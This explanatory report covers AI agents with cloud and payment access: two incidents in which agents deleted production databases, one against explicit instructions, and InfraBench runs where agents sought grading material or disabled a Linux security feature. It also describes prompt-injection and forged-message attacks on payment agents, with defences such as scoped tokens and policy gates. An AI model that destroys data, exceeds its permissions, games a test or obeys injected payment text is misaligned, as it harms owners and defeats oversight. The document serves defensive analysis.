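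PocketOS had created the token only to manage domain names, but it gave full access to the account. Crane complained that Railway had no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens did exist, but conceded that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Railway could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, such as staging, but not to one kind of action. A token for managing domains in production could presumably still have deleted the production database.

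When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model writes such an explanation after the event, so it isn't a reliable record of what caused the choice. The agent ran the deletion despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

Crane and Railway explain the loss of the backups differently. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Crane concluded that Railway stored them in the volume itself. According to Abdelwahab, the API call set off a chain of deletions that made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Railway also keeps offsite copies for emergencies such as the loss of a data centre, even for customers who haven't set up backups.

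PocketOS got all its data back, according to Abdelwahab. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) reports that Crane and Cooper both said the recovery took 30 minutes from when they got in touch, but by then PocketOS had been without the data for about two days. Other customers could not count on a similar recovery. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee said that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

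Removing one permission from the domain token, the power to delete volumes, would have prevented the loss. Railway apparently didn't offer a token without that permission, so PocketOS's practical alternative was to keep the token off the machine where the agent worked.

Railway changed the deletion process instead. Its website already let customers undo a volume deletion for 48 hours, and Railway extended this to the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). The delay helps even if a token has too many permissions, as long as the owner notices the deletion in time.

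Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and limits agents to a fixed set of tools and the projects that the user selects. An agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong project among those selected, so his conclusion that an agent cannot "go rogue" is too strong.

### A live database treated as disposable

Three months later, an agent destroyed another production database without using the control plane. SecurityLab's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) describes a developer who had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's live database, which was hosted by Supabase. The developer let the agent run commands and repair the database's structure without asking for approval.

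The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. Prisma works out what the structure should be by replaying the project's past changes in a second, disposable database, called a shadow database, which it wipes without asking at the start of every run. Some hosting companies don't let Prisma create a shadow database itself, so the user has to supply the address of one, and the agent supplied the address of the live database.

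Prisma reset all 22 tables, which contained the site's users, reviews and other content. It then began to rebuild them from an outdated list of changes, so two tables missing from the list were not recreated. The AI Incident Database records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

The details come from the developer's own Reddit post, but the mechanism is well documented. People make the same mistake too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on Railway's support forum, azarapersi describes losing every table after running the same kind of command on a production database. The post doesn't mention an agent.

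A read-only login to the live database would have prevented the Supabase loss, because Prisma would have received an error when it tried to wipe the tables. The agent could have tested its repairs on a copy, and the developer could then have used a separate login to apply the ones that worked.

A delay on deleting volumes, like Railway's, doesn't protect against a command that empties a database, because the volume still exists afterward. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply called the cases "two very different scenarios", since Railway's safeguards cover volume deletion.

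### How reliably agents repair systems

Two accidents don't show how often agents make such mistakes. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the success of 18 configurations, each combining an agent program with a model. Each configuration made 36 attempts, three at each of 12 tasks. The tasks included restoring power to a server remotely, removing a crashed machine from a group that shared a database, and recovering damaged data. The agents had full administrator rights on test machines, usually 30 minutes per attempt, and no human help.

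After each attempt, a program checked the state of the system and gave partial credit for incomplete repairs.

| Configuration | Average score | Perfect attempts, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5 (highest average) | 89.2% | 28 |
| Cursor with Grok 4.5 (second) | 84.3% | 27 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro (lowest) | 45.5% | 13 |

Even the best configuration left something broken or unfinished in eight of its 36 attempts. On two of the 12 tasks, none of its three attempts was perfect.

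The agents were better at getting a service running than at making the repair last or cleaning up afterwards. Across all configurations, they passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would survive events such as a restart, and 38.9% of those on cleanup. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it may not apply widely. An owner who checks only that the site loads could miss a repair that will fail at the next restart.

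Gao and colleagues also had a language model screen the available logs, covering 515 attempts and 16,511 commands, for dangerous actions. They report 27 flagged commands (0.16%) in 16 of the attempts. In 22 of these commands, the agent tried to find or read the grading material, which is cheating but wouldn't damage a customer's system. Three deleted important files, including live database files that the agent was supposed to repair. The other two switched off a Linux security feature across a group of seven machines because one of its rules was in the way.

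Only five of more than 16,000 commands were destructive or unsafe, but a single command caused the damage at PocketOS. The count is also incomplete, because some logs were missing and Gao and colleagues don't assume that unflagged actions were safe.

Some agents caused damage while only trying to find the problem. In 13 of the 18 configurations, an agent at least once used a diagnostic step that could destroy evidence. One example is opening a damaged database before saving its log of recent changes, which can make the database software discard records needed for recovery. Agents can avoid this by working on a copy.

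InfraBench doesn't yet include managed cloud services like those the web shop uses. Seven of its 12 tasks involve systems spread across several machines. The agents had unlimited rights on every task, so the results don't show how well they would work with fewer rights.

### Checking a change against the live system

A permission rule can allow an agent to delete unused servers, but the agent may be wrong about which servers are unused. He and Yu (2026), in *OpenKedge*, propose a system that checks this before acting. The agent has no cloud credential of its own. It submits a proposal, and OpenKedge looks up which other systems depend on the resource and how much traffic it is handling. Fixed rules then approve the proposal, reject it or refer it to a person. If the rules approve it, OpenKedge creates a short-lived credential for that change alone, defined by three limits:

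```
contract = (action, resources, expiry)
example  = (restart, web server 1, five minutes)
```

OpenKedge also records the proposal, the information it used, the decision and the result, so that the owner can later reconstruct why a change went ahead.

He and Yu tested OpenKedge on two simulated outages based on Amazon's cloud. In one, an agent tried to delete a seemingly unused server that other systems depended on. In the other, an agent tried to reduce capacity during peak traffic. OpenKedge rejected both requests. An ordinary permission check would have allowed them because they were correctly formed and the agent had the authority to make them. In a separate load test, checking the rules took an average of 11 milliseconds per request.

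These simulations show that the design can work, but not how often it would prevent real outages or refuse useful changes. People have to write the rules in advance, so the check can miss dangers nobody thought of. It also depends on an accurate record of dependencies. OpenKedge might have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because the live service was using the volume, but only if every request had to go through OpenKedge. The PocketOS agent found a token and called Railway's API directly, which would have bypassed the check.

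### Limits for an agent with cloud access

The web shop's owner can get much of this protection from ordinary settings, where the provider offers them. The table shows how five rules would have affected the two deletions.

| Rule | PocketOS | Supabase case |
|---|---|---|
| Keep test and live systems in separate accounts | Prevents it, if the agent can find no token for the live account | Prevents it, if the agent has no login for the live database |
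| Give read-only access by default | Prevents it, if the only exception is for domain names | Prevents it |
| Give no power to grant permissions | No effect | No effect |
| Lock important resources against deletion | Prevents it | No effect, because the agent emptied the database from inside |
| Keep backups under another identity | Allows a quick recovery | Allows a recovery up to the latest backup |

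Keeping the test and live systems in separate accounts is safer than keeping them in separate projects in one account, because a credential for the test account doesn't work on the live one even if the agent confuses the two. The agent can then have fairly broad rights in the test account, though the owner has to maintain two sets of settings. The test system should contain invented customer records instead of a copy of the real ones.

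In 2026 Cloudflare and Stripe introduced a scheme that lets an agent open an account, buy a domain and deploy a site itself. A new account contains nothing for the agent to delete, which makes it a fairly safe place to start. Once customers use the site, though, it needs the same limits as any other live system. The owner also has to keep track of which accounts exist.

An agent with read-only access can still investigate a fault and propose a repair through the pipeline. The owner should check what "read" includes, since some read-only roles also expose stored passwords or customer records. An agent that can read a more powerful credential can use it to make changes. For the web shop, a better role would let the agent read error logs and settings but not secrets or the customer table.

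The other limits depend on the rule against granting permissions, although that rule would have made no difference in either case. An agent that can edit roles can give itself permission to delete the database. Less obviously, an agent that can create a server and attach a powerful role to it can run commands on that server with the role's permissions. The owner should therefore also block the agent from creating credentials, attaching roles and changing the pipeline's rules.

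A deletion lock blocks requests to delete a resource through the cloud provider's control plane until someone removes the lock. The agent's role must not include permission to remove it, or the agent may do so to finish its task. Locks suit databases, disks and domain settings, which rarely need deleting, but they would stop the agent from cleaning up temporary test servers. Because the lock doesn't block commands sent directly to a database, the agent also needs a login to the customer database that cannot drop tables.

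The backups should belong to an identity that neither the agent nor the deployment service can use, preferably at another company, which also protects them from a break-in at the first. The live system can be allowed to add backups but not to change or delete existing ones. Railway's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an October attack in which someone obtained and decrypted customers' stored settings, affecting up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Customers often keep passwords and keys in such settings, so the key for deleting backups should not be stored there. The owner should periodically restore a backup to check that it is recent and complete. PocketOS learned only after the deletion that the newest backup it could restore itself was three months old.

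## How agents pay: cards, signed mandates and stablecoins

Unlike a deleted database, a payment can't be restored from a backup. If the web shop's agent sends $12 to the wrong company, the owner's chance of getting the money back depends mostly on how the agent paid.

### Three ways to pay

An agent that holds an ordinary card number can spend up to the card's limit at almost any online shop, and so can anyone who steals the number. A restricted card token is a substitute for the number that works only under certain conditions, such as at a single merchant or up to a fixed amount. The company that issues the token keeps the real card number, so the agent never handles it.

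A mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. It accompanies the card payment or other transfer that moves the money, so the companies involved can check what the user authorised. The main example is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is now continuing work on the specification.

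A stablecoin is a digital currency designed to keep a steady value, usually one US dollar. An agent pays from a wallet, software that signs transfers with a private key. Anyone who copies the key can spend the wallet's whole balance. The transfers are recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single bank controls.

| | Restricted card token | Signed mandate | Stablecoin wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
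| Who holds the secret | The token's issuer keeps the card number; the agent holds only the token | An approval screen outside the model, or the agent's maker, holds the user's signing key; the agent may have a key of its own | Whoever runs the wallet: the owner or a wallet company |
| Who can refuse | The merchant, its payment processor, the card network and the bank | The same companies, which can also check the mandate | The wallet software, before it signs; the seller can also reject the payment |
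| Can it be reversed? | Often, through a refund or a dispute | Depends on the payment method behind it | Usually only if the recipient sends the money back |

### One purchase under AP2

AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay. Each can be "closed", which ties it to one finished order, or "open", which sets limits for an order the agent has yet to find. Some research papers still use the older names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate", which roughly correspond to the open and closed checkout mandates.

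Suppose the web shop's owner is at the laptop while the agent renews the domain. The purchase involves five roles, although one company can play several of them:

1. The owner's agent, which AP2 calls the shopping agent, asks the registrar for a renewal.
2. The registrar, as the merchant, writes a checkout that lists the domain, the period of one year and the price of $12. It signs the checkout, which commits it to those terms.
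3. The agent asks a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which cards are available and chooses one.
4. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a trusted surface, an approval screen that no language model controls. This could be the owner's banking app. The owner reads the details and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface has both mandates signed.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a card token limited to this purchase.
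6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the registrar. The registrar compares the mandate with the checkout it signed, then asks its payment processor for the money.
7. The payment processor checks that the token covers this checkout and charges the card. The registrar and the processor each return a signed receipt.

A hash ties the two mandates to the registrar's offer:

```
signed checkout  = the registrar's signed offer (domain, one year, $12)

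checkout mandate:  checkout_hash  = hash(signed checkout)
payment mandate:   transaction_id = hash(signed checkout)
```

If anyone changes the domain or the price, the hash changes and the checks fail. For the same reason, a thief who copies the payment mandate cannot use it for another order. The design also protects privacy, because the credential provider sees the payee and the amount but not necessarily the items. Someone settling a dispute can use the shared hash to match the two mandates.

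The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that can carry AP2 mandates, also requires the checkout mandate to contain the whole checkout with the merchant's signature. The signature on the mandate therefore covers both the checkout and the merchant's signature.

### When the owner is away

If the owner prefers to approve the renewal in advance, the trusted surface shows open mandates with limits, such as the domain, the registrar and a maximum price of $12. Once the owner approves them, the agent can look for a matching checkout on its own.

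The open mandates contain the agent's public key. When the agent finds a checkout within the limits, it signs the closed mandates with the matching private key, and each closed mandate includes a hash of the open one it relies on. The registrar and the payment companies check both signatures and then compare the order with the limits. AP2 requires them to reject any limit they don't understand. They can also ask the owner to approve the final order personally.

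AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every language model in the process as a possible attacker, so ordinary code must carry out all the checks. This design also helps against a dishonest router. A router could change the domain in the agent's request, but the owner would see the wrong domain on the trusted surface. If the owner were absent, the changed order would have to fit the limits the owner had already approved.

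Two of the protections are weaker than they look. Only the merchant has to check that the items match the checkout mandate, so a dishonest merchant could ignore that limit, leaving the owner to use the mandate as evidence afterwards. AP2 also relies mainly on the agent's own software to avoid using one open mandate for two orders. Credential providers and payment processors "may" reject the second order, but the specification doesn't require them to.

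AP2 is still far from universal. Under UCP, it applies only if both the business and the shopping platform support it.

### One payment over x402

The domain renewal is a typical card purchase, but agents also buy things that cost a cent or less, such as a single weather report. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, released the x402 protocol for such payments in May 2025. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a response code that web standards had long reserved for future use.

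*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that buys weather data for 0.01 USDC, or about one cent in stablecoin. The agent requests the data as it would any web page. The server replies with "payment required" and a quote. The agent's wallet signs a payment for the quoted amount, and the agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached.

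The server usually passes the payment to a facilitator, a separate company or program that verifies the signature and the amount, submits the transfer to the blockchain and waits for confirmation. The facilitator then reports back to the server, which sends the weather data. The exchange takes seconds, and the agent needs no account with the seller.

The seller and the facilitator receive the signed payment but not the wallet's private key, so they can't use that payment to empty the wallet. The agent's side still has to guard the key, and something other than the model should decide which payments the wallet will sign.

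In simplified form, the two messages contain:

```
quote   = (resource, amount, currency, blockchain, recipient, expiry)
payment = (payment number, payer, amount, blockchain, one-time number, time, signature)
```

The payment in this model doesn't identify the resource being bought, although the quote does. To ensure that each payment buys one item, the server itself has to record which payment goes with which resource.

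A developer can combine AP2 and x402. In one of AP2's samples, an agent pays over x402 under a mandate the user signed earlier. The mandate adds proof of what the user authorised, but it doesn't give a stablecoin payment a card's dispute process.

### Threats that AP2's signatures do not cover

AP2 protects a mandate once someone has signed it, but not the product descriptions, tool results and messages that the agent read while drafting it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026) examines this gap in AP2 version 0.2. It lists 48 threats across five ways of connecting the agents, merchants and tool servers, and rates eight of the threats "high" in at least one arrangement.

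These ratings describe what could go wrong if the developer has added no defences. One researcher assigned them, but eight outside experts also rated a sample of 25 threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings matched the researcher's severity level. The researchers found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own and used it for five demonstrations, which together cover all eight high-rated threats.

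In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The agent uses a language model to check the proposed mandate, but a software update has loosened that model's instructions. The merchant claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. The agent accepts this and drafts an open mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who receives the money. The trusted surface presents both as normal flexibility, and the user approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the camera, and every signature is valid.

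The seller's text should not have been able to change the buyer's limit. Aviv and colleagues recommend that fixed code compare the limit with the user's request, and that the seller's text never raise the limit. The trusted surface should also show the exact maximum and warn the user if the mandate allows payment to anyone.

The other four demonstrations rely on missing checks around AP2:

- A shared tool server and the credential provider did not verify which role had made a request.
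- A credential provider that served several merchants did not keep their customers' payment tokens apart.
- An agent accepted a protocol identifier that was almost right and fell back to version 0.1, which has weaker protection against reused mandates.
- The payment companies trusted fraud-risk information that the agent had supplied without a signature.

Most of these are deployment errors, because AP2 leaves the choice of tool servers and hosting to developers. The last one comes from Google's sample code. A developer who followed the specification closely would avoid it, because the specification has the trusted surface collect the risk information and puts that information inside the signed payment mandate.

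Leaving the material behind a mandate unprotected is closer to a design flaw. Aviv and colleagues argue that payment protocols should tie the important parts of that material to the mandate or halt. This would show where a price came from, but a signed product description could still be false.

They also built a scanner that looks for these threats in a developer's code. On their own test system, it found all six expected threats in one setup but only one of two in another. A clean result is therefore useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the code is free of these threats.

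### Flaws in AP2's sample code

Google publishes working examples of AP2 in several programming languages. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) examined the Python examples for version 0.2.0 and reported 14 vulnerabilities in July. None of them depends on fooling a language model, so a better model would not fix them.

Three of the 14 occur in the Python code but not in Google's version written in Go. If the file listing trusted certificate issuers is missing, the Python code skips the certificate check instead of rejecting the mandate, so it accepts mandates that anyone could have signed. It also lets any caller use the merchant's tools, including the one that completes a purchase, and its credential provider checks the mandate but not who is presenting it.

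Eight more appear in both versions or in code they share. In the most instructive case, the software checks that a payment token is unused, makes the payment and only then marks the token as used. Two server processes can both pass the check before either marks the token, so one token can pay twice. Louck reproduced this with 200 trials per setting:

| How the server runs | Trials in which one token paid twice |
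|---|---|
| One process | 0% |
| Two processes, ordinary timing | 30–57%, depending on the delay |
| Two processes, requests timed to coincide | 100% |

The remedy is to check and mark the token in one indivisible step. When Louck put a separate program in front of the server to do this, there were no double payments in any of the 200 trials.

The remaining three are gaps in the specification itself, so correct code would not remove them. According to Louck, AP2 doesn't require proof that an email address belongs to the user, doesn't make sure one-time numbers are fresh, and doesn't enforce limits on the payee. The payee gap looks narrower in the current documentation, which defines such a limit and requires the payment companies to check it. But an open mandate may still omit the limit, as the camera mandate did.

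Louck confirmed on a running server that the merchant tools were unprotected, and established the other 13 flaws by analysing the code. The samples use imitation payment companies, so they put no customer's money at risk. However, AP2's documentation encourages developers to build their own systems from the samples, and developers could easily copy the flaws when they do.

Louck reported the flaws to Google on 6 July. Google's reward programme for open-source security declined the reports, placing them in its OT2 and OT3 tiers. Louck also filed three security advisories on GitHub. Developers who started from the v0.2.0 samples should still check for all 14 flaws, because a decision about rewards does not make the code safe to copy.

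### Flaws in x402

A web server answers a request in milliseconds, but a blockchain takes longer to make a payment final, and until then the payment can still fail or disappear. In a study published in May 2026, Li, Wang and Wang found that many of x402's problems arise between the server's response and the payment becoming final. The study covers more than 25,000 payment requests on local and test blockchains. They also found 11 vulnerabilities across the three open-source toolkits and four live services they examined.

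| Property that fails | Result in tests | Who mainly loses | Where the flaw lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server delivers only after final payment | Up to 5.18% of deliveries went unpaid with an honest facilitator, and all of them with a dishonest one | Seller | Server policy and toolkit code |
| Only the intended facilitator can submit the payment | The buyer paid, but the server still asked for payment | Buyer | Design of one settlement method |
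| One payment buys one delivery | A live service delivered 248 times for one payment | Seller | Gaps in the design and in server code |
| Paid content reaches only the buyer | Shared web caches gave it to people who had not paid | Seller | Server settings |
| Directory listings give agents a fair choice | One misleading listing won 71.8% of agents' choices | Buyer and honest sellers | Design of the directory |

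The division in the last column is rough, because x402's specification leaves several important details to developers. The percentages depend on the test settings and don't show how often criminals exploit real services. The 248 deliveries are stronger evidence, because they happened on a service already open to customers.

When the web shop's owner is the buyer, the directory matters most. Coinbase's directory, Bazaar, lists more than 13,000 servers, and agents choose among them partly by their descriptions. A seller can write a description that makes the model more likely to choose it, or register several fake sellers. In the tests, five fake listings together won 60.2% of the choices, and every payment that followed could still be technically correct.

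Sellers can fix most of the other problems. The server should record the payment number together with the resource, in one indivisible step, before delivering anything. It should tell web caches not to store paid content. It should also wait until the blockchain has added enough blocks after the payment. On many blockchains, the risk falls quickly as the number of blocks, *k*, grows:

```
chance that the payment disappears ≤ e^(−αk)
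```

The constant α depends on the blockchain, and each extra block reduces the maximum risk by the same factor. Waiting for more blocks slows the purchase, which is a drawback for a protocol promoted for its speed. A seller might reasonably accept some unpaid deliveries of a weather report that costs one cent, but that would be unwise for anything expensive.

Li and colleagues privately sent Coinbase three reports on the settlement method, registration in the directory and the missing link between a payment and the resource it buys.

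### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on a mandate proves that someone with the right key signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The other checks confirm that the order matches the merchant's offer and stays within the mandate's limits.

AP2 lets the agent's maker sign on the user's behalf after showing the user the details on the maker's own trusted surface. The merchant then has to trust that the maker got the user's approval and that the agent cannot access the signing key. If the credential comes from a bank or another issuer, the merchant relies on that issuer instead.

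The signature doesn't prove that the price was fair or that the merchant is honest. If the registrar charges $12 for a renewal that costs $9 elsewhere, its signature on the offer is still valid. A fraudulent shop can sign an offer, take the money and send nothing, although the signed offer would help the buyer in a dispute.

Above all, it doesn't prove that the agent chose what the user wanted. An agent may renew the wrong one of two similar domains, and an owner in a hurry may approve it. AP2's documentation argues that the limits keep the possible damage "strictly bounded" even if a model chooses badly. This is true only if the limits are the ones the user meant, and in the camera demonstration the limit was wrong.

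### Limits on each payment

A good payment limit covers five things. For the domain renewal, the owner could set them as follows:

| Limit | Setting for the renewal | AP2 field | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | The shop's registrar only | Allowed merchants and allowed payees | The agent pays a stranger |
| Amount | At most $12 | Amount range | The registrar or an attacker charges more |
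| Purpose | One year for this domain | Line items, with a reference linking the payment to them | The agent buys something else from the registrar |
| Expiry | One hour | Expiry time | Someone uses a forgotten permission months later |
| Single use | One payment | No permission for repeat payments | The agent pays twice |

The payee needs particular care because prompt injection can change it. Louck tested eight models on a different payment platform by putting a false payment address in a service's description. Three models used the false address in at least 99% of trials, three never did, and the other two fell in between. All eight are older than today's best models, but an owner who fixes the payee outside the model doesn't need to know how a newer model would behave.

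Payment limits need an unambiguous unit. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in cents, so $12 is 1200. Yet examples in its documentation show a single-payment limit of 100.50 and a total budget for repeat payments of 1000.00. If one program writes 1200 to mean cents and another reads it as dollars, the $12 limit becomes $1,200. A developer should test for this with a payment slightly above the limit, which the credential provider ought to refuse.

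An exact limit will sometimes block a legitimate purchase. If the registrar raises its price to $12.50, the renewal fails until the owner approves the new amount. This is a small inconvenience for a yearly payment if the agent first tries to renew a few weeks before the domain expires.

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, and the open mandates in its examples last one hour. If a mandate is meant for a single payment, the owner should choose a credential provider that refuses a second one, since AP2 makes this check optional. Subscriptions need different terms, such as monthly payments with a maximum number of payments and a total budget. The credential provider then has to keep a running total.

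A restricted card token can limit a payment to a set payee, amount and expiry date, and to a single use, if its issuer offers those settings. It can rarely restrict what the payment is for, because the payment companies don't normally see which domain the shop renewed. An amount limit without a payee limit would still let a thief spend the $12 somewhere else.

With x402, the seller writes the quote, including the recipient and the expiry time, so these fields don't protect the buyer. The owner's limits have to be in the wallet software or in a policy gate that the agent can't change. Whichever enforces the limits should refuse to sign payments that go to an unknown recipient, are too large or pay for the same thing twice. It also needs a limit on total spending, because many small payments can add up to a large sum even if each is within the limit. The wallet's balance is the last safeguard,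 so the owner should keep only a small sum in it.

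## How well agents spend money and who bears the loss

A spending limit caps the loss from a bad payment, but an agent can still waste money within it, for example by paying twice for the same thing. To measure how often this happens, *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models small budgets of real stablecoin and had them buy information over x402.

The benchmark has 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 research questions that use live data. In one payment task, the agent must calculate the combined market value of two companies. It chooses among sellers, buys data on the companies' share prices and share counts, and submits its answer with an expense report. A program then compares the payments on the blockchain with the sellers' quotes, the data they delivered and the expense report. The agent fails the task if it makes a single duplicate payment, even if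 its answer is correct and it stayed within budget.

Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 79 of the 80 payment tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Models differed most on the 26 adversarial tasks, in which sellers try to cheat the agent.

| Model | Payment tasks passed, out of 80 | Adversarial tasks passed, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 25 |
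| Gemini 4 Argon | 79 | 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72 | 20 |
| Beam 1.0 | 61 | 16 |
| GLM 5.3 | 60 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 56 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 2 |

How well a model kept to a budget did not reliably predict whether it would resist dishonest sellers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 budgeting tasks but only 7 of the 26 adversarial ones. Which company made the model did not predict this either, since OpenAI's models ranked both first and last on the adversarial tasks.

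Each model attempted each task once, so 79 passes out of 80 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 93%. The budgets were tiny, often a few cents, and a model might behave differently with larger sums. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, operates the router that all 12 models ran through, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

An agent can also pay the right price and still produce a poor answer. Claude Fable 5.2 did best on the research questions and passed only 43 of the 76. Chen and colleagues combine both kinds of failure in an estimate of waste:

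```
wasted share   = cost of failed work / total cost
waste per $100 = 50 × wasted share (payments) + 50 × wasted share (research)
```

The full cost of a failed payment task counts as wasted, as does 20% of the cost of a research answer that earns 80% of the marks. The estimates of waste range from $21.0 for Fable 5.2 to $70.8 for GPT-6 Luna. Readers can learn little from them about dishonest sellers, because most of the research cost comes from running the model. Fable 5.2 spent less than a cent on data and $2.20 on running the model per research question, and imperfect research answers accounted for $19.60 of its $21.0.

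### Repeat charges and inflated prices

Nine of the 12 models fell for a seller's trap at least once. In 60 of the 141 cases, the agent paid more than the seller's listed price, and in 52 it paid a second charge for something it had already bought. Together these make up 79% of the cases. Agents paid the repeat charge 48% of the time they met it, compared with 17% for inflated prices.

In one task, a seller asked both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to pay another $0.001 for a data sheet. Opus refused and bought the sheet from another seller for $0.010. Sonnet paid again and failed the task, although it spent $0.009 less than Opus overall. An owner might prefer Sonnet's result in this case, but not its habit of paying again when asked. Sonnet did so on all nine such occasions in the benchmark, and Opus never did. If the web shop's registrar asked for a second $12 payment, the same habit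 would cost the owner that amount.

Fixed code in the wallet could look for both traps with two comparisons:

```
refuse if a receipt shows that the owner has already paid for this item
refuse if the quote is above the seller's listed price
```

Neither rule requires the model to recognise a dishonest seller. Chen and colleagues recommend checks like these but did not test how many honest purchases they would block. The first rule needs a reliable way to tell a repeat charge from a new order, such as next year's renewal of the same domain. Neither rule would detect that a seller had delivered the wrong data, a trap that worked once against Fable 5.2 and once against Gemini 4 Argon.

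### An authorisation check outside the model

A policy gate can also check who receives the money. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested such a gate with attacks from a public contest that ran between March and August 2026. The contest offered $6,500 in prizes to people who could talk an agent at a simulated bank into making a forbidden payment. Participants made 4,371 attempts, nearly all in the first week.

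Uchibeke then replayed the attempts against 14 models from eight companies. In one setup, the bank received every transfer the model requested. In the other, a program first checked each transfer against a fixed policy and blocked any that broke it. The table covers the three contest levels whose policies permitted some recipients and forbade others. Each test is one attack replayed against one model.

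| Result | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Model requested a payment | 28,543 (37.1%) | 25,527 (36.8%) |
| A payment went through | 28,521 (37.1%) | 25,370 (36.6%) |
| A payment reached a forbidden recipient | 140 (0.18%) | 0 |

The check stopped the forbidden payments and let permitted ones through. It blocked 187 of the 25,640 transfers it examined, 148 of them because of the recipient. Since every request in the test came from an attack, these figures don't show how often the check would refuse a legitimate payment.

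The 140 forbidden payments came from only 24 of 790 contest sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. In most cases, the attacker had forged a message that made it look as though the bank had already verified the recipient. Seven of the 14 models accepted the forgery at least once. The forgery had no effect on the check, which compared the actual recipient with the list and did not use the conversation. Five models made no forbidden payments even without the check, but other attackers might have succeeded against them.

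Attempts from the same session resemble one another, so Uchibeke uses the number of sessions to estimate how high the true failure rate could be:

```
upper limit (95% confidence) = 3 / number of sessions = 3 / 790 = 0.38%
```

Without the check, 24 of the 790 sessions, or 3.0%, led to a forbidden payment.

The zero is partly a result of the design, because a program that refuses unlisted recipients can pay one only if it is faulty or bypassed. The check also doesn't assess whether a payment to a listed recipient makes sense, so an attacker who controls one could still profit. All 25,370 tests with a completed payment began with an attacker's message, and Uchibeke did not judge whether the payments were legitimate.

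Uchibeke wrote the specification for the check, founded the company that develops it, and designed and ran the test, so independent replication would be valuable. Uchibeke has published the results and analysis code so that others can recalculate the figures.

### Fraud by a genuine seller

A list of approved recipients doesn't help if an approved seller overcharges. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, divide fraud against paying agents into 20 classes:

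- Six break a rule directly, for example by exceeding a limit or substituting another payee.
- Four keep every payment within the rules and are visible only as a pattern, such as a large payment split into small ones.
- Four involve the agent itself, such as obeying an injected instruction.
- Six involve a seller who is exactly who it claims to be but takes more than it should.

Srivastava and Paul, who work for a company called Gordon AI, tested their own fraud detectors on artificial payment traffic. They generated the traffic from statistics on real services, including 1,068 payments. They set the detectors to flag at most 10% of honest sessions, and the detectors flagged 6.5%. If the detectors flag a class of fraud no more often than that, they effectively can't distinguish it from honest traffic.

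| Fraud by a genuine seller | What the seller does | Sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharge | Charges 15–70% more than its quote | 3% |
| Price discrimination | Charges this buyer more than others | 6% |
| Phantom fee | Adds a fee for nothing | 0% |
| Drip pricing | Adds charges in stages | 43% |
| Retry farming | Gets the agent to pay again for the same request | 100% |
| Silent downgrade | Delivers a cheaper version at the full price | 4% |

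Each row is based on only 25–40 sessions, so small differences between rows mean little. The perfect score for retry farming shows only that the detector catches duplicate payments, whatever their cause. Many duplicates happen without fraud. In the generated traffic, about a fifth of payments fail, and 65% of the retries cause a duplicate payment because the agent doesn't reuse the label that identifies the original request.

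How well a simple price check works depends on how much legitimate prices vary. In Agent Money Benchmark, anything above the listed price counts as a trap, so an exact comparison is enough. In Srivastava and Paul's traffic, 14.6% of legitimate purchases also cost at least 15% more than the quote. Their detector has to tolerate this, which explains the 3% for overcharging. They estimate that catching more overcharges would mean refusing roughly a fifth of legitimate traffic. The web shop can use the exact check for a domain renewal with a published price.

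Ordinary AI security tools don't fill the gap. Srivastava and Paul tested garak, a scanner from the chipmaker Nvidia, on the four classes that involve the agent itself. It correctly flagged a jailbreak, which is an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules, but detected none of the four classes. An agent can plan to split one payment into three to stay under a limit without any jailbreak.

### What each party can observe

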